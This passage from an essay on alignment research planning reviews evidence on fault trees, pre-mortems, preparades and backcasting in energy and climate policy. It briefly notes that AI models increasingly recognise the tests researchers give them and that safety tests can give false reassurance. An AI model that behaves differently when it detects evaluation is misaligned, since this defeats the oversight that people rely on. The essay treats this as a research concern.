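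When people consider only two outcomes, the distortion often disappears. Redelmeier and colleagues asked some students for the chance that the heart patient would survive his stay in hospital, and others for the chance that he would die. The average estimates were 78 and 21 per cent, which add up to 99. Support theory predicts that such estimates will add up to 100, but they don't always. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, report experiments in which some sets of estimates added up to more than 100 per cent and others to less.

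### What a list leaves out

If naming a cause makes it seem more important, leaving it out should make it seem less important. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (first published in 1978, reprinted in 2012), tested whether people notice when causes are missing. A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. Theirs covered the reasons a car might not start, with six main branches, such as a weak battery or a defective fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. They asked students to imagine 100 trips delayed by a car that would not start and to say how many of the delays each branch caused.

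Some students saw the full tree, and others saw one with three of its six branches missing. Students with the full tree attributed 7.8 per cent of delays to "all other problems". According to Slovic and colleagues, that share should have risen to 46.8 per cent for one of the shortened trees, because "other" now had to cover starting problems, ignition problems and mischief, but it only doubled. The students moved about a fifth of the missing share to "other" and spread the rest over the three branches they could still see. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought cars fail to start less often.

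Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. This is less encouraging than the baseball and football results, in which knowledge reduced explanation bias.

Omissions probably do more damage to a ranking of research than explanation bias does. Suppose a group lists three threat models but leaves out the danger, described by Bowkis and colleagues, that developers approve an unsafe system because their pieces of evidence share blind spots. The fault-tree results suggest that the group would assign too little risk to "other" and too much to the three listed threats, and that it might also underestimate the total risk. Research on unlisted threats, which are likely to include many neglected problems, would then get too little priority. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that presenting one branch as two made it seem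 more important. A group could similarly inflate a threat's importance if its members described it in slightly different words.

They tested only a list of failures. A list of requirements for success could have the same weakness, but with a different result. If the group overlooks a requirement, success will look easier to reach than it is.

Part of the error may come from how people interpret the list. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations, which they call availability, ambiguity and credibility. Availability means that the missing causes did not come to mind. Ambiguity means that the labels are unclear, so someone might file a faulty ignition switch under the battery branch rather than forget it. Credibility means that people may trust the list and assume that whoever drew it up included everything important. A research group that starts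 from a respected organisation's list of threats could make the same assumption, while a group that starts from a blank page would miss threats only because its members did not think of them.

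## The pre-mortem, and tests of imagined failure against imagined success

In Klein's pre-mortem, every member of a group starts with a blank sheet of paper, so nobody can rely on a ready-made list of threats. Its main purpose is to get people to speak up. Klein thinks one reason so many projects fail is that people who see a weakness in the plan don't mention it while there is still time to change the plan.

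### Klein's procedure

A pre-mortem starts with a briefing, because people can only find fault with a plan they know. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 guide from an association of contractors at American nuclear and energy sites, recommends extending the briefing past construction into the first period of operation, so that the team also notices problems that would appear only in use. Alignment researchers would similarly need a briefing that covers what a company does with their technique after they publish it. The guide also suggests inviting a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project who is likely to challenge its assumptions.

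The leader then announces that the plan has failed. In an earlier version of Klein's steps, which *The pre-mortem* reproduces, the leader claims to look into a crystal ball and see a disaster so embarrassing that the team members no longer speak to each other. The crystal ball doesn't show the cause. After the announcement, the team stops arguing about whether the plan will work and discusses only why it failed.

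Next, everyone writes down reasons alone and in silence. EFCOG allows up to 20 minutes. McDermott, who works at the American research organisation MITRE and learned the method from Klein, allows two. Klein especially wants the reasons people would normally hold back as impolitic. At one large company, an executive wrote that a billion-dollar environmental project had "failed" because interest waned when the chief executive retired. Silence also keeps the reasons independent. In ordinary brainstorming, according to EFCOG, the most vocal members dominate and the others follow. The Hindu's *Pre-mortem exercise* reports that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman similarly argued that the method's use of individual reasons prevents groupthink.

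The leader then goes round the room, and each person reads out one reason that nobody has given yet, until the lists run out. Klein has the project manager go first, which probably shows everyone else that criticism is welcome. EFCOG points out that taking one reason at a time stops the first speaker from using up everybody else's.

The last step is to turn the reasons into changes. In Klein's article the project manager does this after the session, but other versions involve the whole team. EFCOG's teams work out a response to each risk together, and each member can then put three sticky notes on the risks that worry them most. McDermott asks everyone to spend two minutes answering the question "What can I do to reduce chance of a fiasco?"

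### How the exercise licenses dissent

Klein demonstrated the problem at a class he taught in 2022, which McDermott attended. He showed the audience the agenda and asked for questions or comments, but got none. When he then asked whether anyone had silently questioned it, people all over the room raised their hands. McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events but assumed Klein had a reason for them.

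Declaring the plan a failure makes criticizing it less risky. Someone who points out a flaw in an ordinary meeting may look disloyal or negative, but once the leader has asked everyone to explain a disaster, a good criticism makes the critic look perceptive. McDermott remembers feeling pressure in a pre-mortem, as a new graduate, to say something insightful and prove worthy of being in the room.

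Klein's best example comes from a project to give military planners new algorithms. A team member who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting said during the pre-mortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. This led the algorithm's developers to share a powerful shortcut that they had been reluctant to mention. But Klein invented the method, so he naturally remembers the sessions in which it worked, and he doesn't say how many produced nothing useful.

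People also speak frankly in a pre-mortem for a reason that may limit its use in setting research priorities. The management writers Koller and Lovallo say that a pre-mortem comes after the decision to go ahead and is not supposed to change it, which changes people's incentives. A critic can be frank partly because the criticism won't end a colleague's project. A group choosing between research programmes has not made that decision yet, so someone who lists the ways a rival programme could fail is competing for its funding, and that programme's defenders have reason to list fewer failures than they can think of.

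The protection also depends on who might see the list. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing about American national security strategy, warn that the results of a pre-mortem, or just news that one took place, could leak to the press or Congress and weaken support for the strategy. They therefore held theirs quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record. AI companies face a similar difficulty, because a list of ways their product could cause a catastrophe would embarrass them if it became public.

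Imagined success doesn't obviously give people the same freedom. Someone who thinks a plan is hopeless can politely convey that doubt by writing "we succeeded because we replaced the slow algorithm". But this takes more ingenuity than writing "the algorithm was too slow", and a sceptic can just as easily fill the page with praise. Klein seems to see some use for the positive version. His online course for ShadowBox, *The Power of Pre-mortems*, now includes a variation called the "Success Scan" for planning that starts from a goal.

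### Trials against other ways of finding fault

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, gave 178 university students a plan for responding to an outbreak of H1N1 flu. Each student did a pre-mortem, listed pros and cons, listed only cons, wrote a critique or was in a control group. According to Collins, the pre-mortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. The students then wrote down solutions, and confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group. A team that completes Klein's whole procedure may therefore lose less confidence than the first result suggests.

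The gap between the pre-mortem and the cons-only list may reflect differences in severity as well as certainty. Participants in a pre-mortem imagine that the plan has failed completely, while people listing cons may write down minor flaws. Imagining a catastrophe could lower confidence more than imagining a minor flaw, even if neither is certain.

Experiments at Michigan Technological University came closer to separating the effect of treating failure as certain from the effect of thinking about failure. They compared the pre-mortem with a worst-case exercise, which also directs attention to severe failure. Among 72 people who reviewed their own group's plan for an engineering task, the two exercises did not differ significantly in the number of reasons for failure or solutions they produced. Among 82 people who reviewed a complex and unfamiliar plan, the pre-mortem produced more reasons.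 The exercises produced different kinds of reasons in both experiments. Treating failure as certain may therefore help most with unfamiliar plans, which would suit alignment research, but the experiments also differed in whose plan people reviewed.

The most informative trial judged the reasons themselves. Gallop, in *How to Catch a Black Swan*, a thesis on risk identification, compared the pre-mortem with brainstorming. The participants were 101 experienced project professionals from government and the defence industry, of whom 51 used the pre-mortem, according to Dickinson (2018), in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*. Collins describes the procedure:

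- Teams of four to six people had 45 minutes to identify the risks of adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse, and to recommend changes to the plan.
- A panel of senior academics, who did not know which method a team had used, scored each risk for creativity and plausibility and each change for creativity and usefulness. Anything that scored above 70 on both measures counted as high quality.
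- The scenario came from a real project that had missed some "black swans", meaning hard-to-predict and potentially catastrophic events. The panel checked which teams had thought of them.

The pre-mortem teams produced more high-quality risks and better changes to the plan, and they were better at finding the black swans. Few studies in this literature have a measure like the last one, which compares what people imagined with what happened. But it rests on one historical project and few teams. The 101 participants worked in teams of four to six, which makes 17 to 25 teams, so about a dozen at most used each method. Gallop reports that the pre-mortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests, which suggests that others showed no clear difference.

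Silent writing could also explain much of the advantage in Gallop's result. People in a pre-mortem first write alone, while brainstorming teams usually talk from the start. *Premortem*, by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, cites a 1991 meta-analysis which found that groups brainstorming together come up with fewer unique ideas than individuals do. If silent writing does explain the advantage, a team that imagined success and wrote in silence might do just as well. *The Accounting Review* has retracted a study that seemed to settle part of this question, *A Field Experiment Comparing the Outcomes of Three Fraud Brainstorming Procedures* (2010), which reported that open discussion produced the fewest unique ideas among 2,614 auditors.

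The same doubt applies to *Impact of the Type of Audit Team Discussions on Auditors' Generation* (Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa, 2009), a trial with 111 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Dickinson reports that the auditors identified more fraud risks, and of higher quality, with the pre-mortem than with brainstorming.

EFCOG's guide reports that project teams at the Savannah River Site, an American nuclear facility, held 39 pre-mortems over almost eight years and identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per session of about three hours. Teams later went through each project activity by activity to look for more. Of the 425 risks that reached the projects' official registers, 313, or 74 per cent, came from the pre-mortems. The later reviews found the rest, which had a similar mix of serious and minor risks.

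EFCOG concludes that the method is very efficient, but the record has no comparison group. The pre-mortem also came first, so it got the credit for every obvious risk that any method would have found. The more useful finding for an alignment group is that experienced engineers, working on projects they understood, missed a quarter of the risks they eventually registered, and the missed risks were about as serious as the ones they found. Researchers who imagine an AI disaster know much less about their subject and should expect to miss more.

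Few trials measured whether a plan worked better afterwards. *Premortem light* (2016) did, with 48 members of an American military officer training programme, who completed six unfamiliar field challenges in small teams. Each team used a shortened pre-mortem for three challenges and its usual way of checking plans for the other three. With the pre-mortem, teams made better plans, got stuck on one approach less often and made fewer errors, and the course took no longer overall. This is good evidence that the exercise can improve results when a team can act on its worries within minutes. Feedback on research plans comes much more slowly, and the trial did not test whether imagining success would have helped as much.

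### Imagined failure against imagined success

Two research teams have directly compared imagining failure with imagining success. Keysor and colleagues showed 53 students an email that appeared to come from their university's IT department, warning of a possible security breach and giving them five days to change their passwords. The students rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that the plan would succeed and how well they understood it. Some then imagined that the plan had completely failed and wrote down why, others did the same for complete success, and the rest did an unrelated task. Everyone then gave the ratings again.

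Confidence fell more in the pre-mortem group than in the other two, by 0.81 standard deviations, a large effect. The group that imagined success, which Keysor and colleagues call the promortem group, did not differ from the control group. This is surprising, given explanation bias. With about 18 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate rise. Or people who read a plan may already assume that it will work, so imagining success changes little. If that is right, a research team holding a preparade on its own programme mostly rehearses what it already believes, and a pre-mortem changes its views more.

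The promortem and pre-mortem groups in Keysor and colleagues' study both started from a finished outcome and explained it. They differed in whether that outcome was good or bad, although Keysor and colleagues describe the promortem as forward reasoning and the pre-mortem as backward reasoning.

They also ran a second experiment, with 43 students, to test whether a pre-mortem works better in a group than alone. Neither confidence nor understanding differed significantly, although with so few people the experiment could have detected only a large difference. Klein's original purpose was to help people voice dissent that they might suppress to avoid offending a boss. Students working alone don't face that pressure, and their confidence evidently drops anyway, so experiments on confidence reveal little about whether pre-mortems serve that purpose.

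*Problems with Premortems*, by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, reports four much larger experiments, which also tested individuals. Three were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans in advance, and the fourth was a pilot.

| What participants tried to do | People | Paid according to results? |
|---|---|---|
| Predict professional basketball playoff results | 937 | Yes |
| Make fantasy football predictions | 708 | Yes |
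| Achieve a personal health goal | 615 | No |
| Solve anagrams (pilot) | 85 | Yes |

Participants first made a prediction or set a goal. In the pre-mortem condition, they then imagined a bad result and listed at least two reasons for it. In the preparade condition, they did the same for a good result. Each study also had a neutral condition, which was either no exercise or a "preflection", in which people imagined the outcome without being told whether it was good or bad. Participants could then try to improve their result, for example by researching the teams or updating their prediction. They also reported how well they expected to do.

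The pre-mortem lowered confidence, especially compared with the preparade. People who imagined failing were also more likely to blame causes outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and less likely to blame their own skill or effort. Gandhi and colleagues call this a self-serving attribution bias, the tendency to explain one's failures by circumstances and one's successes by one's own qualities. Despite their lower confidence, participants in the pre-mortem condition were no more likely than the others to act to improve their results.

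Calling the blame a bias assumes something about the true causes. Someone who predicts basketball results badly may well have been unlucky, and then luck is the correct explanation. The researchers' reading is more plausible for the health goals and the anagrams, where effort matters more. The contrast with the preparade also supports it, because if skill decides how many anagrams a person solves, it should appear on both lists, whether they imagine solving many or few.

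The lack of action may have at least two explanations. People who blame the weather have nothing to fix, so the blame effect may cancel any motivation from lower confidence. Or the exercise may have stopped too early. Klein's procedure ends with a search for repairs, and Keysor and colleagues asked participants for solutions, whereas Gandhi and colleagues gave people a chance to act without asking what they would change. Klein has objected to shortened or careless versions before. He and two co-authors wrote an unpublished manuscript, which Gandhi and colleagues cite, on the misuse of pre-mortems on Wall Street. In the cadet trial, by contrast, people worked in teams on tasks they were about to perform, and their performance improved. Dickinson also describes a classroom study of 187 undergraduates by Luth, Flinchbaugh and Crawford (2017), in which teams that used a pre-mortem took steps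 to improve their results during the semester.

Gandhi and colleagues' findings appeared in the 2022 *Academy of Management Proceedings* and won prizes that year. Gandhi's curriculum vitae (2023) lists a follow-up with Duke and Schweitzer called "Debiasing and the Law of Unintended Consequences", with a final field experiment in progress. The later version (2025) still includes the awards and talks, but the paper is not among the publications, working papers or selected research in progress. Nobody appears to have published a full account or an independent replication. The evidence for the blame effect therefore comes from a large sample but a short report, and it deserves less weight than the evidence for the drop in confidence, which separate experiments have found.

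### Whether lower confidence is a gain

In most of the trials, a drop in confidence counts as a success for the pre-mortem, but that is correct only if confidence was too high. If a research plan has a 40 per cent chance of working, a pre-mortem that lowers a team's estimate from 70 to 55 per cent halves its error, from 30 points to 15. A pre-mortem that lowers the estimate from 40 to 25 per cent makes an accurate estimate 15 points too low.

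People tend to be overconfident about their own plans, so a pre-mortem probably helps an ordinary project team more often than it hurts. But some alignment researchers already think disaster is the likely outcome, so lowering their confidence further would not correct any overconfidence. They would gain from a pre-mortem only if it turned up causes of failure they had not considered.

The trials with students don't show whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate. Keysor and colleagues had no outcome to compare with the ratings of the password plan. Gandhi and colleagues could have used the basketball and football results to check whether the less confident participants were also better calibrated, but they report only confidence, reasons and action.

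Even when a pre-mortem finds real problems, it may change little. Daniel Kahneman, who strongly recommended the method, guessed that a pre-mortem on a plan about to be adopted would lead people to adjust the plan but usually not abandon it. Small improvements are worth an hour's work to a company about to launch a product, but they are not enough for a field that may have put its people on the wrong problem.

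A pre-mortem can also make a group too cautious. Miller and Rosenblum warn that participants may use it to water a plan down or delay it in the hope of removing every risk, and that a very low-risk plan may have little upside. This matters for research because ambitious projects have more ways to fail. A pre-mortem on a bold attempt to verify a powerful system's goals will produce a longer and more frightening list than one on a small improvement to an existing test, but that is no reason to prefer the small improvement.

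### Blame and the imagined AI disaster

Suppose a company's safety team imagines that its latest model has caused a catastrophe. If the blame effect applies, the members will write that a competitor forced the pace, that managers ignored warnings or that the government failed to regulate. They will be less inclined to write that their own tests gave false reassurance, the failure Bowkis and colleagues warn about. The team would then leave out the causes it knows best and could do most to remove.

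The bias may be weaker in many AI exercises than in the experiments. Gandhi and colleagues' participants explained their own failures, so they had a self-image to protect. An academic who imagines a disaster at a company has less at stake and may blame the company's researchers freely. The bias should be strongest when a team imagines its own technique failing, which is also when its members know the most.

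A technical group isn't wrong to list causes it can't control, such as competition between companies, which could well contribute to a disaster. A field that pools its lists could pass that point to people who work on policy. The harm comes when a group uses its own list to choose its own research, because it may then conclude that nothing it does will matter, or that it should drop technical work for political work it is badly suited to.

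Imagined success could introduce the opposite error. If people credit good results to their own skill, a team that studies the internal activity of neural networks will probably attribute an imagined good future to progress in that field. The team would then come away with a higher opinion of its existing research. A pre-mortem at least doesn't raise that opinion, even if the team escapes some criticism.

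Several changes to the exercise might reduce the blame effect, though nobody has tested them for this purpose. The leader could end with McDermott's question about what each person can do to prevent a fiasco, which directs attention to causes within their control. The leader could also choose a failure that is hard to excuse, for example that the team's method passed every test and the company relied on it, but it did not work. Or two research groups could run pre-mortems on each other's programmes. Neither would have a reason to protect the work under review, although groups competing for the same funding would be biased against each other's work.

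## Backcasting in energy and sustainability planning

Experimenters have mostly studied imagined outcomes over minutes or weeks. Energy and sustainability planners have worked backward from imagined successes for about 50 years, on problems that take decades to solve. Their work is closer to what alignment researchers would attempt, but they have rarely checked whether their plans helped.

### Lovins's two energy paths

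Backcasting began as a reaction against forecasting. In the 1970s American energy agencies and companies projected past growth in demand into the future and then asked how to supply it. Lovins (1976), in *Energy Strategy*, reported that Americans were using about 75 quadrillion British thermal units ("quads") of energy a year and that most official projections for 2000 ranged from 130 to 170. Meeting this demand would require 450 to 800 nuclear reactors, 500 to 800 large coal-fired power stations and at least 1,000 new coal mines.

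Lovins, a physicist who represented the environmental group Friends of the Earth in Britain, instead worked backward from a desired future. He sketched an economy that ran almost entirely on renewable energy by 2025, with demand peaking at around 95 quads, and asked what Americans would have to do, and when, to get there. He called this route the soft path and thought it would be "invisible to anyone working forward in time by incremental ad-hocracy".

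Starting from the end changed how Lovins saw the problem. He asked what people wanted energy for and found that 58 per cent of the energy Americans actually used went on heat, while only about 8 per cent had to be electricity. He concluded that the country's main problem for the next few decades was a shortage of clean heat, which building power stations would do little to solve. He most wanted to see small, clean ways of burning coal developed, for use until solar heating took over. He complained that the federal solar budget favoured huge desert collectors and satellites and neglected solar heating for whole neighbourhoods. A forecaster who extended the growth in electricity demand would have had no reason to notice the shortage of clean heat.

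Lovins was right about energy demand but wrong about supply. Americans used about 99 quads in 2000, far closer to his figure than to the official ones. But they still got most of their energy from fossil fuels in 2025, when his sketch had renewables meeting virtually all their needs. *The Road Not Yet Taken* (2026), a retrospective from RMI, the institute Lovins co-founded, argues that the soft path is now cheaper and more practical than ever. His critics doubted from the start that it was practical, and *Soft vs hard energy paths* collects ten of their essays, including "The Road Not Taken--and Wisely So". His success with demand suggests that working backward can expose a bad assumption, in this case that energy use had to keep growing, though it doesn't make anyone follow the path.

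### Robinson's steps, with an example

John Robinson, a Canadian researcher, named the method in *Energy backcasting* (1982), which proposed setting policy goals first and then working out how to meet them. According to *Backcasting for a sustainable future* (Quist, 2007), Robinson wanted to compare how feasible different futures were and what each would involve, and he always insisted that he was not producing blueprints. He also thought planners could look back from an undesirable future to find out how to avoid it. Backcasting can therefore start from failure, although planners have nearly always started from success.

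Robinson's 1990 version has six steps. Damsø, Christensen and Kjær (2014), in *Back to the Future*, drew up an energy plan for the Danish region of Zealand using a closely related sequence, so their figures can illustrate his steps:

1. **Determine objectives.** Damsø and colleagues wanted Zealand to run entirely on renewable energy by 2050 and to produce that energy itself.
2. **Set goals, constraints and targets.** They ruled out imported biomass (plant material used as fuel), because growing it could change how people use land elsewhere. They allowed only as much local biomass as the region could regrow each year, and kept food production at its current level.
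3. **Describe the present system.** In 2008 the region used 96 petajoules (PJ) of energy. Oil was the largest source, mainly because of transport.
4. **Specify outside variables,** meaning things the planners take as given. Demand would grow to 187 PJ by 2050 if nobody acted, and the region's renewable resources could supply 129 PJ.
5. **Construct the scenario.** They assigned wind power to electricity, manure to biogas and household waste to incineration. Only then did they decide how to use the more flexible sources, such as energy crops, choosing whatever wasted least. The finished system had 41.6 PJ of electricity to spare for the neighbouring Copenhagen region.
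6. **Analyse the impacts.** Robinson had in mind social, economic and environmental effects. Damsø and colleagues mostly considered how robust the system was, and noted that the surplus would let the region accept some inefficiency in return for flexibility.

Zealand would fall 58 PJ short in 2050 if demand grew unchecked. Damsø and colleagues estimated that efficiency measures could save up to 112 PJ, bringing demand down to 75 PJ. The region therefore has to achieve at least half of those savings, and more to cover energy lost in conversion. No mix of wind turbines and biogas plants could replace these savings, because the 129 PJ supply estimate already includes all the renewable resources the researchers could measure. Considering the goal and the constraints together shows that saving energy is indispensable, which a list of promising technologies would not reveal.

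Working backward from the goal, the step that gives backcasting its name, is the vaguest part of the method. Quist compared four versions and found that the two with a separate backcasting step did not describe any tools for it. *Transition Scenarios via Backcasting* makes the same criticism and quotes Karl Dreborg, a Swedish researcher, who thought backcasting was better seen as "a general approach than as a method". Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy (2006) point out in *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation* that a team may plan forward from the present with the endpoint in mind instead of working backward. The experiments in which people planned from the last step to the first may therefore have little relevance to many published backcasts.

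### Does alignment suit backcasting?

Dreborg set out in 1996 when backcasting is most useful. Quist lists his conditions:

- The problem is complex and persistent.
- Solving it needs major change.
- Dominant trends are part of the problem.
- Markets don't deal satisfactorily with its externalities, the costs that fall on people outside a transaction.
- There is enough time to develop alternatives that take long to mature.

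Dreborg distrusted forecasts when the trend was harmful, because a forecaster who extends such a trend treats it as a fact that everyone else has to adapt to. The energy agencies did this when they planned reactors to meet growing demand. Dreborg also thought that people's sense of what is reasonable could prevent change.

Alignment fits this condition fairly well. Spending on AI capabilities is outpacing spending on safety, and models increasingly recognise the tests that researchers give them. A research plan that extended current practice would include many more of these tests, even as they become less useful. But some trends could help, and a group that treated all AI progress as part of the problem would miss them. AI systems are getting better at research, for example, and developers hope to use them for safety work too.

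Alignment also has clear externalities, since a company that releases a dangerous system bears only part of the cost of a disaster.

Researchers disagree about whether alignment needs major change. *Consolidating backcasting* (Kishita, Höjer and Quist, 2024) describes a version of backcasting by Mattias Höjer, another Swedish researcher, that begins by checking whether such change is needed. The team first asks whether it could reach the goal without changing existing structures, and if so, it should use ordinary planning. On this view, alignment researchers who expect today's training and testing methods to keep working, with improvements, should plan in the ordinary way. Researchers who expect those methods to fail on more capable systems have a reason to backcast. A group that decides to backcast has therefore already taken a position on how hard alignment is, and should state that position.

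Alignment fits the condition about time least well. Energy backcasts typically look 40 to 50 years ahead, because infrastructure takes that long to replace. If AI systems outperform the best human research teams in 2027, there will be little time to develop anything that isn't already under way. *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, avoids this problem by including a delay in its good future. Backcasting allows this, but every later step then depends on governments achieving the delay, so working out how to achieve it becomes more urgent than any work the extra years would make possible.

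### Detailed visions, principles and stakeholders

Lovins and the Zealand team both described a particular future in numbers. The Natural Step, a sustainability organisation that began in Sweden, advises against this, warning that very specific scenarios can limit innovation. It recommends starting from principles that any sustainable society would have to respect. Quist summarises these as using fewer resources, reducing emissions, protecting biodiversity and ecosystems, and using resources fairly and efficiently. The Natural Step compares the approach to chess, in which players know what counts as checkmate without knowing what the final position will look like.

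Companies including Ikea and the carpet maker Interface have used the method. Top managers commit to it first, and then as many employees as possible help to generate ideas. In *Backcasting - a framework for strategic planning* (2000), Holmberg and Robèrt, who developed the approach, recommend backcasting where present trends are part of the problem.

Principles would suit a field whose members disagree about the future they want. Two researchers might never agree on what society should look like in 2040, but both could accept that nobody should release a system whose behaviour in tests is no guide to its behaviour in use. They could identify a research problem from that principle without writing a story about the future. Working from principles might also reduce people's tendency to believe a detailed story after writing it, though nobody seems to have tested this.

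Chess players have an advantage, however, because the rules define checkmate exactly, whereas alignment has at least three competing ideals and no agreed test for any of them. Principles also mostly rule things out. The Zealand team could not have used them to conclude that half of its efficiency savings were indispensable, because that conclusion required a date, a boundary and quantities.

Other planners worried more about who wrote the vision than about how detailed it was. According to Kishita and colleagues, Quist and his colleague Philip Vergragt proposed in 2006 that the history of backcasting had three phases. Energy planners developed the method from the mid-1970s, others applied it to sustainability from about 1985, and from the early 1990s Dutch, Swedish and Canadian researchers brought in stakeholders, people who had an interest in the outcome or would have to carry out the plan.

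Quist's own version has five steps. Participants agree on the problem, develop a vision of the future, work back from it, draw up an agenda for research and action, and then try to get organisations to adopt the agenda. They can return to earlier steps as they learn. Wilson and colleagues compare four projects of this type, which differed greatly in what they produced:

| Project | Goal | Who took part | What the backcast led to | Length |
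|---|---|---|---|---|
| COOL, Netherlands | Cut greenhouse gases by 80% by 2050 | Government, business, civil society | Main obstacles and the people who could remove them | 2 years |
| Sustainable Technology Development, Netherlands | Sustainable technology by 2030–50 | Government, business, researchers, public interest groups | Research programmes and alliances | 8 years |
| SusHouse, several European countries | Sustainable clothing care, shelter and food | Mostly people outside government | Designs for products and services | 2.5 years |
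| Georgia Basin, Canada | A sustainable region by 2040 | Local and regional policymakers | Policies | 6 months |

The Dutch technology programme is the closest model for a group setting research priorities, because it started from social needs and ended with a research agenda. Its planners asked how people could meet those needs with a twentieth of the environmental burden. Slight improvements to existing products could not achieve that, so participants had to look for different ones. In an alignment exercise, the equivalent would be a safety standard that current methods clearly cannot meet.

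### What happened after the projects

Researchers have written far more about how to backcast than about what backcasting achieves. Kishita and colleagues found 753 papers published between 1973 and 2022 that used the term in their title, abstract or keywords, but only a few efforts to compare methods systematically.

Quist's thesis is the main exception. Evaluators had previously looked at backcasting projects soon after they ended, or in one case three years later. Quist studied what had become of three Dutch projects after five to ten years. The projects covered alternatives to meat, household food and combining several uses of rural land. He asked whether participants had followed up on the results, whether other organisations had taken them up, and what explained the differences. He reports that follow-up over such periods varies considerably between projects.

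A group that completes a backcast therefore can't assume that anyone will act on it. Quist's study is limited as evidence that backcasting causes change. He had no comparison projects using other methods, so he couldn't tell which follow-up would have happened anyway. He had also worked on meat alternatives for the Dutch technology programme and run a backcasting project on household nutrition himself, so he wasn't a detached observer.

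Japanese researchers have experimented with a related method called Future Design, in which people take the viewpoint of a later generation. Timilsina, Kotani and Nakagawa (2020), in *Exploring the possibility of linking and incorporating Future Design in Backcasting*, describe a game with six "generations" of three players each. Each generation either preserves a shared resource or takes more for itself, which permanently leaves less for later generations. In field versions in Nepal and Bangladesh, city dwellers tended to take more for themselves. They made more sustainable choices if they first imagined themselves as a later generation, said what they would want the present one to do, and then decided from their own position.

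In planning workshops in Japanese towns, some residents have spoken on behalf of people living decades from now. Timilsina and colleagues report that this brought up issues affecting future generations as well as solutions to current problems. These results suggest that looking back from the future can change what people consider important, not just how many reasons they can list. But the evidence comes from researchers who promote the method, and people can care more about future generations without knowing what will help them. Alignment researchers probably already care but lack that knowledge.

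In a more recent review, *Walking together by asking questions*, Saglietti, Holmén and Holmberg (2026) compare backcasting with prefiguration, in which activists try to live now by the arrangements they want in future. They think backcasters could learn from activists about who brings about change and how to close the gap between knowing what to do and doing it. They draw on 118 publications and offer a framework, but do not test whether it works better. A laboratory could try something similar by running its own AI systems under the oversight rules it hopes everyone will adopt by 2040. This would quickly show which rules it lacks the tools to follow.

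### Objections and replies

A backcast can describe a path in detail without identifying who should take it. Robinson's 1990 steps for backcasting don't specify who sets the goals or include the people who would have to carry them out. Damsø and colleagues acknowledge that the region of Zealand has no significant formal authority over energy planning, so municipalities, utilities and state agencies would have to carry out the plan.

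Planners have responded by adding this step. Kishita and colleagues describe how Quist's participants ask what has to change, how, and who has to do it. A 2026 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog suggests sorting the affected groups and working out whether each would have to change its values, assumptions or resources. Businesses may resist higher minimum pay and shorter hours, for example, while most private individuals would welcome them. A similar exercise would help alignment groups, whose success stories often depend on governments or rival companies. For the delay in *AI 2040*, a group would have to ask who would agree to use the verification tools, as well as who could build them.

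Wilson and colleagues argue that backcasts often have little influence on current policy because planners focus on the vision and spend little time choosing what to do first. They propose ending with value-focused thinking, a method from decision analysis in which the group separates the ends it cares about from the means of reaching them, invents several options, and scores each option against the ends. This shows trade-offs that a pleasant vision can hide. Wilson and colleagues also note that backcasters start from uncertainty but then don't deal with it. Some planners try to address it by combining backcasting with exploratory scenarios, which Kok et al. (2011) describe as a way to study how outside forces might interact.

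Whoever chooses the vision also shapes the research agenda. Lovins valued thrift, neighbourliness and local control as well as efficiency, and he preferred small, decentralised technologies. Involving more people helps, but organisers can still make the most important choices beforehand. In the Dutch technology programme, ministry officials and industry leaders approved the twentyfold target and the 40-year horizon before participants began. Timilsina and colleagues add that existing planning methods largely ignore future generations. If an AI company backcasts from a future in which it has safely built superintelligence, it will not identify research aimed at making it workable not to build superintelligence.

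Dave Snowden, a management theorist, raises a deeper objection in his post for The Cynefin Co. He places backcasting in a tradition of defining an ideal end state and then trying to close the gap between it and the present, which assumes that planners understand cause and effect. He accepts that this makes sense in energy policy, where scientists and engineers can judge objectively whether a step is feasible even if nobody knows how to win political support for it. He also says that people agree more easily about the distant future than about the present, when changing policy has political downsides. If so, a group that quickly agrees on a vision for 2040 may only have postponed its disagreements.

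Backcasters have a partial answer. Robinson didn't intend blueprints, and The Natural Step avoids describing the end state in detail. Dutch planners who use a related approach, transition management, pursue several visions at once to keep options open. But none of this provides the understanding of causes that Snowden says the method needs. The Zealand team could add up petajoules, whereas alignment researchers have no unit for safety and can't calculate how much a proposed technique would provide. They can check whether some parts of a plan are feasible, for example by estimating how many inspectors a treaty would require. For the rest, a backcast can only show which unproven claims the plan depends on.

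### Climate pathways

Backcasting is used most today in climate policy, where modellers start from a limit on warming and work out what the world would have to do to stay within it. Warming rises roughly in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, so a limit on warming implies a limit on total emissions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, estimated that from the start of 2020 the world could emit about 500 billion more tonnes and keep an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Annual emissions were about 40 billion tonnes. If they fell in a straight line to zero over *T* years, the total would be 40 × *T* / 2 billion tonnes. This reaches 500 billion when *T* is 25, so on that path emissions would have to reach zero by around 2045.

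In *Net Zero by 2050* (2021), the International Energy Agency set out a path for the whole energy system to reach net-zero emissions in 2050. It found that almost half of the emissions cuts in 2050 would have to come from technologies that were still prototypes or demonstrations. It singled out advanced batteries, equipment for making hydrogen from water, and machines for capturing carbon dioxide from the air. It also estimated that governments needed to raise about $90 billion for demonstration projects before 2030; at the time, they had budgeted roughly $25 billion.

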